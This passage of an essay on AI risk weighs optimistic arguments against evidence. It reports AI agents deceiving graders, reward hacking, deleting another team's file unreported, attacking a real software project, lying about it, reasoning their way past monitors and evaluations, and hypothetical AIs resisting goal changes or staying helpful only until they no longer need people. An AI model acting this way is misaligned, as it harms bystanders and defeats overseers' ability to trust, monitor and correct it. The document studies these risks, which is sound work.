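Belrose and Pope's treatment of misbehaviour has aged less well. In 2023 the best-known failures were "jailbreaks", in which users tricked a chatbot into ignoring its rules. Belrose and Pope did not think these were evidence against our ability to control AI, since a person was still directing the chatbot. But in July 2026, OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face without any user tricking them. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board as they looked for ways to deceive the program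 scoring them.

### "Grown more than designed"

Pachocki describes AI as "grown more than designed". Developers write the training procedure and select the data, then computers repeat a fairly simple step an enormous number of times. Nobody can fully describe the resulting system, though researchers can find small mechanisms inside it, much as neuroscientists do in a brain. Large training runs are still experiments, and Pachocki says their results sometimes surprise OpenAI.

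Training also shapes behaviour without specifying a goal. Suppose a developer wants working programs and rewards a model whenever the program it writes passes a set of tests. A model that aims to write working programs will earn the reward, but so will one that aims only to pass the tests. As long as writing a working program is the only way to pass, the two models behave identically and training rewards them equally. They can behave differently once they are able to edit the tests, because the second model could then achieve its aim without writing a working program.

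Gradient descent might not remove a secret plot. It would remove machinery that lowered the score or did nothing for it. But a model with the wrong goal might score well as the best way to avoid further changes, using the same planning ability that it could later use to pursue that goal. Understanding human values would not prevent this, since a con artist also understands what honest people expect. Belrose and Pope could reply that such a model is an unnecessarily complicated result of training, and that gradient descent would find a simpler one first. Nobody has a theory of training good enough to settle the disagreement.

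Pachocki separates two kinds of alignment. Goal alignment is whether an AI tries to do what someone has asked. Value alignment is whether it has principles that still lead it to act reasonably when its instructions conflict or the situation is unfamiliar. He considers value alignment more important in the long run. The main difficulty is generalization, or how a system applies what it learned to situations that were not in its training, which more capable systems will encounter more often.

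One of the main ways developers currently teach a model good conduct is to have other AI systems compare its actions with written principles and reward it accordingly. This works only to the extent that the training covers the right situations or the model generalizes well from those it does cover. Pachocki writes that during the Hugging Face break-in, the agents followed a rule against manipulating people but did other things that went against the spirit of what they had learned elsewhere.

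Developers can also build on the examples of good conduct in human writing, which is close to what Belrose and Pope had in mind. Pachocki objects that later training can undo the effect. If developers push a model hard enough toward very difficult objectives, it can learn to twist well-intentioned-sounding thoughts to justify whatever achieves the objective. Written principles don't guarantee good conduct either. Anthropic's principles say Claude should "basically never directly lie or actively deceive", but Semafor reports that in a UK government safety test, the company's Claude Mythos model wrote malicious code, created fake accounts to press a developer to accept it, and then falsely claimed it had made an innocent mistake. Testers had asked the model to carry out cyberattacks, but it had no permission to do this to real people.

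### Domestication and shared ancestry

AI is more like a domesticated animal than a rival because people select it. People turned wolves into dogs over many generations by keeping and breeding the animals that suited them. AI companies keep the models that behave usefully and build later ones from the same methods and data, and customers can stop using a model that misbehaves. Zico Kolter, a co-founder of the AI safety firm Gray Swan, hopes that publishing test results will encourage a "race to the top" in which companies compete on safety, according to the Ukrainian-language report *OpenAI and Anthropic AI agents cheat far less than competitors* (InternetUA, 2026).

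The success of domestication is weak evidence that people could control a superintelligence, because people domesticated animals they could overpower. The economist Noah Smith, whose argument the Chinese site Huxiu summarizes, was accidentally bitten on the finger by his pet rabbit. He only had to clean the wound and put a plaster on it, but a tiger might have killed him. People choose pets that are smaller and weaker than they are, so they can train them, and restrain them if the training fails. People would also train a superintelligence, but they might not be able to restrain it if the training failed.

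Selection also works on the behaviour people can see. A dog that is gentle with its breeder is usually gentle by temperament, and it doesn't know that the breeder is deciding which dogs will have puppies. An AI system may know that it is being judged, so a company that selects for good test results could end up with a system that is good at tests, especially if customers also want tasks finished quickly and rarely check how they were done.

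Wolves were also good candidates for domestication because they already lived in families, formed attachments and responded to one another's signals. Children are likewise born liking affection and company, so parents do not have to create that liking. Evolution gave AI systems none of these dispositions, so rewarding a system for kind behaviour might produce the behaviour without anything like a child's reason for it.

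Neanderthals and modern humans had much more in common than people and AI do. They descended from the same ancestors, felt hunger and pain, raised helpless infants and could have children together. A Neanderthal who met a modern human could have guessed most of what the stranger wanted. Pachocki warns that AI comes from a fundamentally different process, so people cannot take for granted that it follows human principles or extends them to new cases as a person would.

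Shared ancestry did not save the Neanderthals, and it may have made matters worse. Neanderthals and modern humans had such similar bodies that they ate the same animals and wanted to live in the same places. AI does not need food, and its lack of human biology removes one source of sympathy but also many reasons for conflict. Human writing may partly make up for the missing ancestry, since a model trained on it can, in Pachocki's words, "simulate facets of human behavior". It is much less certain that the model also acquires the concern for others that often lies behind such behaviour.

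### How often AI agents cheat

Tests of reward hacking give some idea of how often developers get the conduct they want. An agent reward hacks, or cheats, when it passes the check on a task without doing the task as intended. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, measures how often agents do this on ordinary tasks. Faisal reports that each model went through 25 scenarios in 11 computer environments, with every variant repeated five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without reporting the deletion.

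Gray Swan takes the share of runs with cheating in each scenario and averages these shares. Its results, including those that Faisal reports, range from almost no cheating to cheating in most runs:

| Model | Developer | Average share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
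| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Small differences between models may be due to chance. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. The gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash is too large to be due to chance.

The results support Belrose and Pope on an important point. One of the most capable models available cheated least, so greater ability does not always bring worse conduct. Claude Opus 5.5 also cheated much less than Claude Opus 5, so a company can improve on its own earlier work. The Decoder reports that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, similarly found in its own tests that cheating was "substantially shaped by the specifics of the techniques used to train the model" and did not depend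 on raw capability alone. Developers' choices evidently matter a great deal, and the disanalogy with Neanderthals depends on that.

On the other hand, Google probably did not want Gemini 3.8 Flash to cheat in nearly two-thirds of runs. Companies have released models that behave very differently from how any sensible customer would want. The low scores show that good conduct on these tasks is achievable, but competition and customer pressure have not made every developer achieve it. If a badly behaved superintelligence could do irreversible damage, the least careful developer might matter more than the best one.

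Even a low rate adds up. If an agent cheated independently in 0.8% of tasks, the chance of at least one cheat in 100 tasks would be

1 − 0.992^100 ≈ 55%

Most such cheats would be trivial, and ordinary work may offer fewer temptations to cheat than Gray Swan's scenarios. But people who rely on an AI system to run something dangerous would need it to cheat far less often.

Measured rates of cheating also depend on how reliably researchers detect it. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, notes that they usually rely on human inspection or AI judges, either of which can be unreliable. Efroni instead plants opportunities to cheat inside the tasks, so that a computer can automatically detect whether an agent takes one. This makes the count more trustworthy, but it can't detect kinds of cheating that nobody thought to plant opportunities for.

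Developers can't rely on asking a model whether it cheated. UK AISI ran five models through 475 cybersecurity tests each, and they cheated in between 7.8% and 14.1% of them, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that the models did not consistently admit to attempted cheating, and described it as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules rather than been dishonest, but that would still mean developers had failed to convey what they wanted.

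### Conduct at higher levels of ability

An agent can behave well in a test because it has no opportunity to do anything worse. If it cannot break into the computer that grades its work, nobody can tell from its score whether it would. Greater ability gives an agent options it didn't have in earlier tests. Developers cannot safely run real tests of the most important ones, such as disabling the people or systems that oversee it. They can build a simulation, but a more capable system is also more likely to recognize one.

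This is already a problem for today's tests. Anthropic warns that a model may behave differently if it recognizes an evaluation, and that finding no mention of a test in its written reasoning is far from enough to rule this out. It adds that models may show different rates of bad conduct partly because testers failed to find the situation most likely to provoke each one. A low score could therefore mean that the model behaves well or that the tests missed the situations in which it behaves badly.

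An agent's conduct can also depend on what its teammates do. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate cheat, and 94% cheated if the teammate's work had been accepted. Most agents still copied the cheat when it was labelled as rejected. When agents were given a new problem and an empty record of teammates' work, 70% of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen nothing.

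Vaid then connected agents in networks of 256. Among those with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. The agents copied one another's bad techniques much as people copy useful ones. A developer who tests models one at a time would miss this, but one who knew about it could test them in groups or limit what they see of one another's work.

Belrose and Pope reasonably answer worries about much greater ability by arguing that it will not arrive all at once. If each model is only slightly more capable than the last, people can use a model they already trust to check its successor. This check becomes difficult when the successor proposes plans whose consequences neither people nor the older model can foresee. The older model may judge fairly whether a described outcome is good, but it can miss an outcome that nobody has described. A small flaw in one model could also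 affect how it checks the next.

OpenAI checks its models mainly by reading their reasoning. The models write out steps before they act, and the company tries to reward only the result, so that training gives them no direct incentive to keep bad intentions out of the steps. Pachocki calls this method critical but writes that OpenAI can rely on it less and less. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and developers have to supervise many of those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and can do more without writing any down. He hopes to slow this decline, partly by training monitors that examine a model's internal activity directly.

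More testing would help. If a model behaves well in 1,000 independent trials, a developer can be about 95% confident that its failure rate in similar situations is below 0.3%. But that estimate doesn't apply to situations that differ from the trials in important ways, and a more capable system will face many of those.

Pachocki believes no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. He wants developers to direct more automated research towards these problems and to slow down when their confidence in safety falls behind, with shared standards that outside auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce. Unlike the Neanderthals, AI developers can slow the arrival of a stronger successor, but only if they act before a system can prevent them from correcting it, and only if their competitors slow down too.

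## The reply that a smarter successor would be kind

Developers would have much less need to control a superintelligence if it treated people well of its own accord. Some people expect this because they think any sufficiently intelligent mind would discover what is right and act on it. Others point out that humans have extended moral concern to strangers and animals as they learned more, or expect a created mind to be grateful to its makers. A more modest argument is that a superintelligence would spare people even if it cared about them only very slightly, because doing so would take so little of its resources.

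### The orthogonality thesis

The usual answer to the idea that intelligence brings kindness is the orthogonality thesis. As Bostrom (2012) formulated it in *The Superintelligent Will*, more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. His examples include an AI that wants only to count the grains of sand on Boracay and one that wants to make as many paperclips as possible. He thinks either would be easier to build than an AI with human values.

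Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. He allows for a few exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory for complicated goals, and an intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

The orthogonality thesis concerns what is possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that people defend this modest claim and then argue as if they had shown that hostile AI is likely. The objection is fair, because if the thesis is true, it refutes only the idea that a superintelligence would have to be kind. The chance of an unkind one depends on how developers train it.

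Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the case for AI risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. An AI that escaped human control would need general intelligence, the broad ability that people have. The orthogonality thesis is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, the skill of pursuing a given goal. A generally intelligent being could also ask whether its goal was worth pursuing, as people do. For example, an adult playing chess with a small child may decide that the point is for both to enjoy the game, and let the child win.

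Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Writers on AI risk suppose that it could realize it cannot win if someone turns it off, and even that killing all humans would improve its chances. But they do not suppose it could realize that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find it arbitrary to allow the first two thoughts but not the third.

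Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the AI could consider all these thoughts but would judge them by the goal it already had. Suppose an AI that wants paperclips wonders whether to preserve ecosystems instead. It would compare the two goals by how many paperclips each would produce, because it has no other standard. Switching would usually mean fewer paperclips, so it would keep its goal. It might switch if a more powerful AI offered it a huge number of paperclips for doing so, but its reason would still be to get more paperclips.

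Häggström's reply works for a machine with one clearly defined goal. But a person brought up to care only about paperclips would also feel hunger, affection and sympathy, and could use these to criticize the upbringing. Today's AI models may be more like people in this respect, because training gives them many tendencies that sometimes conflict. Such a model might well revise its goals on reflection, but whether it became kinder would depend on which tendencies it started with and which prevailed.

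### Moral truth

Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or wants. If they are right, a superintelligence might discover moral truths much as it discovers mathematical ones.

Häggström points out that moral realism alone would not make a smarter successor behave well. Any sufficiently intelligent agent would also have to be able to learn the moral truth, and knowing it would have to compel the agent to act on it. He calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order", and philosophers dispute every part of it. If moral realism had an even chance of being true, and each further condition had an even chance given the previous ones, the chance of all three holding would be one in eight. Häggström concedes that if all three hold, his argument about the paperclip AI fails, because he assumed that an AI could keep a goal like making paperclips after learning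 the moral truth.

Philosophers have long disagreed about the condition on motivation. David Hume thought that a belief about what is good cannot move anyone to act without some desire, whereas Kant connected greater rationality with both better moral insight and a stronger motive to follow it. Bostrom argues that the orthogonality thesis could hold even if Hume was wrong, because an AI might have a desire strong enough to override its moral beliefs, or might be extremely intelligent without ever forming the beliefs that would move it.

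Bostrom illustrates the gap between intelligence and full rationality with a man invented by the philosopher Derek Parfit. The man cares about his future pain in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays, so he would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. Parfit considered this irrational, but Bostrom observes that the man could still be a superb planner. An AI could similarly lack whatever faculty people use to grasp moral facts and still plan better than anyone.

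Müller and Cannon question whether an agent can have real moral insight and no motivation to act on it. They think that anyone who argues for AI risk by assuming this is possible has to defend the assumption.

Even a superintelligence that learned the moral truth and obeyed it might not spare people. Häggström recalls a case from Bostrom's 2014 book in which morality requires maximizing pleasure. Human brains are very unlikely to be the arrangement of matter that produces the most pleasure per kilogram, so a perfectly moral AI would replace them with one that produces more. Bostrom suggested a compromise in which people would keep the Milky Way and the AI would convert the other galaxies.

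### Moral judgement and conduct in Mythos 5

A July 2026 incident during a UK AISI test provides evidence on whether an AI that can recognize harm will avoid causing it. Asked to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), internet access was on, the usual safeguards against cyberattacks were off, and Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs. AISI (2026) found that these actions did no real-world harm.

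In October the institute published *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of what had gone wrong. During a long task, a model periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code and removed wording that misleadingly described real people as simulated. They then added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the project's maintainer, who looks after its code, was real and had nothing to do with the test. Some copies of the model continued the task with a simulator in place of the internet. The researchers asked other copies directly about the maintainer and the limits of the test.

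With about four of these additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the limits. Yet with all 16, it kept attacking or preparing to attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it continued in only three of 25. Mythos 5 therefore responded strongly, though not reliably, to a prohibition, after facts about who would be hurt had not changed its behavior.

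Mythos 5 often justified the attack by concluding that the maintainer was simulated. When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, in 90% of its answers it treated the project's file of instructions for Claude as a sign of a fake, although many human programmers keep such a file. In some answers, it cited dates in 2026 as evidence of a simulation, although Anthropic had released it in June 2026. All the clearly invalid arguments that the researchers found supported the conclusion that would have made the attack acceptable. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training had favoured conclusions that let the model finish its task, but they lacked the information about its training needed to confirm this.

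These results are evidence against the idea that a system that can identify harm will avoid it. They are weaker evidence about moral knowledge, because a correct answer to a direct question may only repeat what people usually write about hacking. The copies that attacked may also never have considered the question. Across the models tested, only 11% to 57% of attacking runs contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. Someone who believes that moral knowledge always motivates could reply that Mythos 5 did not really know the attack was wrong. That may be correct, but it makes the belief much less reassuring, because people would then need a way to tell moral knowledge from merely correct answers.

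Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 8% for the less capable Claude Opus 4.8, though Opus 4.8 often ran out of memory before the end. The rate rose similarly across OpenAI's models, from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra. Greater ability evidently did not make these models more considerate. It may have made them more dangerous, since Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles as the reason they didn't complete an attack.

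Newer Claude models did far better, with a rate of 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5. But they also suspected an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which mentioned that suspicion in only 2% of runs. The researchers could not tell how much of the improvement came from better values and how much from recognizing the test. GPT-6 Astra's result is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of runs it described its tool results as fabricated in its reasoning. All the experiments involved cybersecurity challenges, so they do not show how often the same gap between judgement and conduct appears in other work.

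### The expanding circle

The philosopher Peter Singer describes a more gradual route from reason to kindness in his 1981 book *The Expanding Circle*. He argues that human ethics grew out of an evolved concern for relatives and for people who return favours, and that reasoning then widened this concern. People who defend their conduct to others have to give reasons that others could accept, and they find it hard to explain why their own tribe's suffering should count and another tribe's should not. Singer compares reasoning to an escalator, which can carry people further than they meant to go. The abolition of slavery and laws against cruelty to animals fit this account. If he is right, a superintelligence might go much further than people have.

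History does not show that reasoning was the main cause of widening moral concern. Over the same centuries, people became richer and safer, and traded more with strangers. Excluded groups also pushed for change themselves. Enslaved people rebelled, workers went on strike and women campaigned for the vote. Humans might have no comparable way to put pressure on a superintelligence.

Singer's account also begins with creatures that already care about someone. Reason extends that concern to more individuals, but it may not be able to create concern where there was none. An AI whose only goal was to make paperclips could understand the argument that this goal has no special importance from a neutral point of view, and still go on making them.

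Our treatment of orangutans is a counterexample to the idea that greater intelligence makes a species kind. Many people admire orangutans, yet people have cleared large parts of the forests in Borneo and Sumatra where they live, and all three species are now critically endangered. Someone who buys biscuits made with palm oil usually has nothing against orangutans and may not know that the oil came from land that used to be forest. Orangutans are a better test of the expanding circle than Tegmark's rhinos, because they are closely related to us and people can easily recognize their intelligence and their attachment to their young.

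Animal farming, of which Singer is one of the best-known critics, is a harder case for his optimism. People kill roughly 80 billion land animals for food every year, most of them chickens. Intensive farming spread in the same decades that scientists learned a great deal about what animals can feel.

But people have also gone to considerable trouble to help animals that could do nothing for them in return. Most countries gave up commercial whaling in the 1980s, partly because of public sympathy for whales. In central Africa, rangers and vets have helped mountain gorillas recover from a few hundred in the 1980s to more than 1,000. Families pay for operations on elderly cats. No other species is known to organize the rescue of another, and it is hard to see how a much less intelligent one could. If an animal already cares about others, intelligence probably helps it care about more of them and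 help them more effectively.

Humans set the terms of this kindness. Conservation has often begun only after most of the animals were dead, and it favours species that people find beautiful or interesting. Dogs outnumber wolves by more than a thousand to one, but their owners decide where they live and whether they breed, and have bred some to have such flat faces that they struggle to breathe. People in a similar position might be well fed and even loved, but they would have lost control of their future, the outcome predicted in the second species argument.

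### Gratitude and maternal instincts

People who expect an AI to feel gratitude or attachment are usually thinking of children. Children become attached to the people who raise them, and many look after their parents in old age. Evolution probably favoured these feelings, because infants who stayed close to their parents were more likely to survive and adults who returned favours were more likely to receive help. Bostrom notes that an intelligent alien from a social species might well have feelings such as loyalty to its group or concern for its reputation, since it too would have evolved, but an AI need not have any of these feelings.

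He allows that an AI made by copying a person's brain in detail might inherit that person's motives, though the copying or later improvements could corrupt them. It would be much easier to believe that such an AI was attached to people. Today's models learn from human writing, which includes a lot about gratitude, but they have no childhood or parents.

It is also unclear what an AI would be grateful for. People usually feel grateful when someone has tried to help them, and a company that builds a model to sell the model's work has not obviously done that. If the model could feel resentment, it might equally resent being used this way.

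Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, argued at an AI conference in Las Vegas in August 2025 that people would not be able to keep much smarter machines submissive. He said people should instead try to give them something like maternal instincts, because a mother and her baby were the only case he knew of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one. In this comparison the AI is the mother, even though people made it. Hinton acknowledged that he did not know how to give an AI such instincts technically.

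His proposal implies that kindness has to be built in, since developers would not need to add an instinct if intelligence produced kindness automatically. Human mothers protect their babies because evolution favoured a disposition that helped their offspring survive, not because they are cleverer than the babies. Crocodiles guard their young for the same reason. Developers would have to find a substitute for that process, and they would face the problem that training can produce caring behaviour without making the system care.

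If they succeeded, the result might be fairly stable. Bostrom argues that agents generally have a reason to preserve their final goals, since they are more likely to achieve a goal if they still have it later. This reason leads the paperclip AI to resist changes to its goal, but it would apply equally to an AI that really cared about people. A loving mother would refuse a pill that made her indifferent to her child, even if it gave her much more free time.

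The comparison is less attractive in other ways. Mothers constantly overrule their babies, which is tolerable because babies grow up, but people might remain in the baby's position permanently. A mother also loves particular children and may harm others to protect them, so developers would have to make sure that the AI's "children" included everyone.

### Very slight concern

A superintelligence might spare people even if it cared about them much less than a mother cares about her child. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, argued this in a 2023 online exchange with Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who expects a misaligned superintelligence to kill everyone. Christiano said that people care at least a little about what weaker creatures want, and that an AI might too. If it controlled resources far beyond Earth, even a tiny amount of concern could lead it to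 leave people alive. He did not think this made an AI takeover acceptable, and he thought one might still kill a great many people.

Sunlight gives a rough idea of the cost. The Sun shines in all directions, and the share of its light that reaches Earth is

(Earth's radius / (2 × distance to the Sun))² = (6,371 km / 299,200,000 km)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's energy. An AI that left Earth this share and captured the rest would give up the same proportion as someone with a million dollars who lost a twentieth of a cent.

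Soares's main objection was that even if sparing humans would take few resources, this does not help unless the AI has the right kind of concern. It could value many things slightly, and most of them do not involve leaving existing people free to live as they wish. Even an AI that valued something related to people might prefer to store recordings of their brains, or to replace them with altered humans who were easier to satisfy. The flat-faced dogs show that people can be fond of an animal and still breed it into a form it would hardly have chosen. An AI might also have an equally slight desire that conflicted with human survival, such as curiosity about how people respond to extreme conditions.

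An AI would also have to give up much more to spare people at the beginning. Before it could build power plants in space, it would depend on Earth's energy, metals and factories, and keeping the planet habitable could slow its growth considerably. People might also try to switch it off or build a rival. An AI that cared only slightly about people could decide that leaving them alone during this period meant giving up too much, even if it would later have meant giving up almost nothing. It might still have self-interested reasons to spare them.

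The orangutan is a weaker counterexample to Christiano's argument than to the expanding circle. Protecting a forest costs farmers and timber companies a noticeable part of their income, so people might destroy it even if they cared fairly strongly about orangutans. If people had a billion times their present resources, they would probably protect every orangutan. This gives Christiano's argument some support, since it suggests that people often fail to help weaker species because of the expense, not because they don't care at all. But this evidence comes from humans, who evolved to care for their young and their companions, and an AI would have to get its slight concern from somewhere else.

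## The reply that a smarter successor would need us

A superintelligence that cared nothing for people might still keep them alive out of self-interest. It might depend on their work, gain from trading with them, or find that attacking them would do it more harm than good. These arguments appeal to people who doubt that developers will solve alignment, because they are meant to hold even for an AI with goals of its own. They also suggest that humanity's position would differ from that of the Neanderthals, since there is no sign that modern humans needed anything from them.

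### Dependence on human work

AI runs on power, chips and networks that people supply and maintain. Richards and colleagues argue that a superintelligence would recognize this and try to preserve humanity, because people are as fundamental to its existence as oxygen-producing plants are to ours. They therefore think mutualism, in which two species benefit each other, is far more likely than competition.

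For now, AI does depend on people. An AI that killed everyone today would not last long, because most power grids would soon fail and nobody would replace the computers as they broke down.

The comparison with plants is less reassuring. People have cleared about a third of the world's forests since the last ice age, mostly to make room for crops and livestock. We need plants, but that does not protect any particular forest. Similarly, an AI that needed people for work such as mining metals or repairing power stations would have a reason to keep enough workers alive, but most of the world's eight billion people do not do that kind of work.

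Being needed does not give people control either. Medieval lords depended on peasants for nearly all their food and wealth, yet many peasants could not leave the manor without their lord's permission. An AI could rely on human workers for decades while deciding what they built and where they lived.

Richards and colleagues consider whether a superintelligence could manipulate people into building power plants for it. They propose preparing by tackling the deception that AI already makes possible, using public education and software like phishing filters. That might work against crude tricks, but an AI with money could pay construction companies to build the plants. These companies already build data centres for customers they know little about.

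An AI's dependence on people would end if machines could do the physical work. Richards and colleagues wrote in 2023 that an AI might decide people were superfluous if mining, shipping, power stations, chip factories, data centres, cable-laying and the supply chains connecting them all ran without people. They thought this was a long way off because robotics was advancing much more slowly than AI.

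Robots have improved considerably since then. In November 2026, Google DeepMind released a vision-language-action (VLA) model, which turns camera images and written instructions into a robot's movements. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) calls it the company's most capable VLA model. In a trial on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, humanoid robots picked metal brackets out of bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed. The Chinese-language report *DeepMind releases Gemini Robotics 2.5* (iFeng, 2026) gives a success rate of 96%, but says the company did not disclose the number of attempts, the length of the task or the speed of the line.

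A 96% success rate is impressive but still leaves a lot of work for people. If each bracket were a separate attempt, a robot would finish a set of 25 without a mistake only about 36% of the time (0.96^25). A worker can pick up a dropped bracket, but in a fully automated factory the machines would have to detect and correct their own mistakes.

Results on other tasks were uneven, and a robot with such results is not ready to maintain a power station. Another Chinese-language report, *Google unveils its strongest VLA for robots* (Zhidongxi, 2026), says that success at closing a toolbox lid rose from 0% with an earlier model to 93%, but success at sweeping rubbish into a dustpan rose from 0% to only 52%. According to Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*, the previous version, Gemini Robotics 2, could unscrew a light bulb 92% of the time but screw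 one in only 36% of the time.

Richards and colleagues are still right that AI cannot maintain itself. Their claim about the pace of robotics looks weaker than it did in 2023, because robots now run on AI models and improve as those models do. A company can install a better model on all its robots within hours, although it still has to build the robots.

That limit could disappear quickly once robots can build robots. If a million robots could carry out every stage of the process and doubled their number each year, there would be about a billion after ten years. AI's dependence on us could therefore last a long time and then end within a few years. An AI that planned ahead would have good reason to be helpful while it still needed us.

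### Comparative advantage

Trade might give an AI a reason to keep people around even after machines could do every job better. A party has a comparative advantage in producing something if it gives up less than others do to produce it. Suppose that a human and a machine can both bake bread and make tools:

| | Loaves per hour | Tools per hour | Tools given up for each loaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1 | 1 | 1 |
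| Machine | 10 | 100 | 10 |

The machine is better at both jobs, but it could make ten tools in the six minutes it takes to bake a loaf. The human gives up only one tool per loaf, and so has a comparative advantage in baking.

Suppose they trade five tools for each loaf. The human bakes for an hour and receives five tools, but could have made only one in that time. The machine makes the five tools in three minutes, half the time it would have needed to bake the loaf. Both gain at any rate between one and ten tools per loaf.

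Now suppose anyone can run another copy of the machine for $1 an hour. A machine bakes ten loaves in that time, so competition between machine owners pushes the price of a loaf down towards 10 cents. By the same reasoning, the price of a tool falls towards one cent. A human who bakes one loaf an hour cannot charge more than the machines do, and so earns 10 cents an hour, which is below the cost of living anywhere in the world.

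Comparative advantage still exists in this example. The human earns ten times as much by baking as by making tools, and an hour's baking now buys ten tools instead of five. But the assumption that the number of machines is limited no longer holds. With only one machine, each loaf it baked meant ten fewer tools, so it could gain by paying a human to save it time. With cheap copies, one machine can bake while another makes the tools, and nobody has to pay more than $1 for an hour of machine time.

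The example of an hourly wage of one loaf leaves out the cost of ingredients. If the flour in each loaf costs 50 cents, the loaf sells for 60 cents, and the baker, who still earns only 10 cents an hour, has to work six hours to buy one. If machine owners also want wheat fields for solar panels, and their bids push the cost of the flour up to $2, a loaf takes 21 hours. The theory of comparative advantage implies that people are better off trading than not trading, but it doesn't guarantee that they can live on what they earn. Without trade, people who own no land may be unable to feed themselves.

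Something like this happened to horses. American farms had about 26 million horses and mules in the late 1910s but about three million by 1960. The animals were as strong as before and could still do farm work, but tractors did most of it so cheaply that a horse's work no longer paid for its feed, and farmers bred fewer horses. Unlike horses, people can own machines and vote for a share of what the machines produce, so low wages need not make them poor, but they would then depend on keeping their property and votes.

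In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the legal scholar Salib and the philosopher Goldstein defend a more careful version of the argument from trade. They accept that an AI could copy itself, but point out that every copy needs chips and electricity, so something will still be scarce. Whether people can earn a living depends on what is scarce.

Salib and Goldstein give the example of an AI whose goal is to discover as many prime numbers as possible. There are infinitely many, so it never runs out of work. If chips are scarce, every hour a chip spends controlling a repair robot is an hour it does not spend finding primes. The AI may then do better by hiring people to look after its computers and giving them, say, the formula for a vaccine in return. People do not need AI chips to live, so keeping them alive uses little of the AI's scarcest resource. But if energy is scarce, people compete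 with the AI for it just by living. Salib and Goldstein write that the AI would then have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark".

The scarce resource could also change. Salib and Goldstein suggest that an AI short of energy might help build fusion reactors and then run short of chips instead. A shift from a chip shortage to an energy shortage is at least as plausible, since an AI with enough robots could build more chip factories, and every new chip would need power for as long as it ran. If chips are easier to build than power stations, an AI might have a reason to hire people only for a short time.

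Hiring people also takes time and effort. If an AI needed one hour of a chip's time to repair a computer but two hours to explain the job to a person and check the result, it would do the repair itself. Chimpanzees climb better than people, but nobody hires them to pick fruit, because explaining the job would be too much trouble. An AI could explain a job to people more easily, because it could talk to them. Salib and Goldstein also speculate that an AI trained on human writing might simply prefer that people do certain jobs.

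### Trade among modern humans

Trade may have contributed to the Neanderthals' extinction. In *How trade saved humanity from biological exclusion* (2005), the economists Horan, Bulte and Shogren proposed that modern humans prevailed because they traded. The Economist's *Homo economicus?* (2005) describes their thesis as the first to attribute "the very existence of humanity" to trade and specialization.

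Specialization lets people spend their time on what they do best. Suppose one member of a band can catch four rabbits or make one coat in a day, while another can catch one rabbit or make one coat. If both divide the day equally between the two jobs, they produce two and a half rabbits and one coat. If the first only hunts and the second only sews, they produce four rabbits and one coat. A population that traded this way could raise more children. Its carrying capacity in the competition equations would rise, and it could leave too little game for a population that did not trade.

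The evidence for this theory is thin. According to the economics website Econlib, Shogren pointed to signs that early modern humans brought raw materials from far away and that their inventions spread widely. Econlib's blogger complained that the paper contained too much superfluous mathematics and too little convincing evidence. One of the groups Shogren mentioned, the Gravettians, lived in Europe after the Neanderthals had disappeared. Villa and Roebroeks found no significant difference between how far Neanderthals' stone and modern humans' stone had travelled. Newswise quotes the three economists as writing that exactly how modern humans caused the extinction "is unknown".

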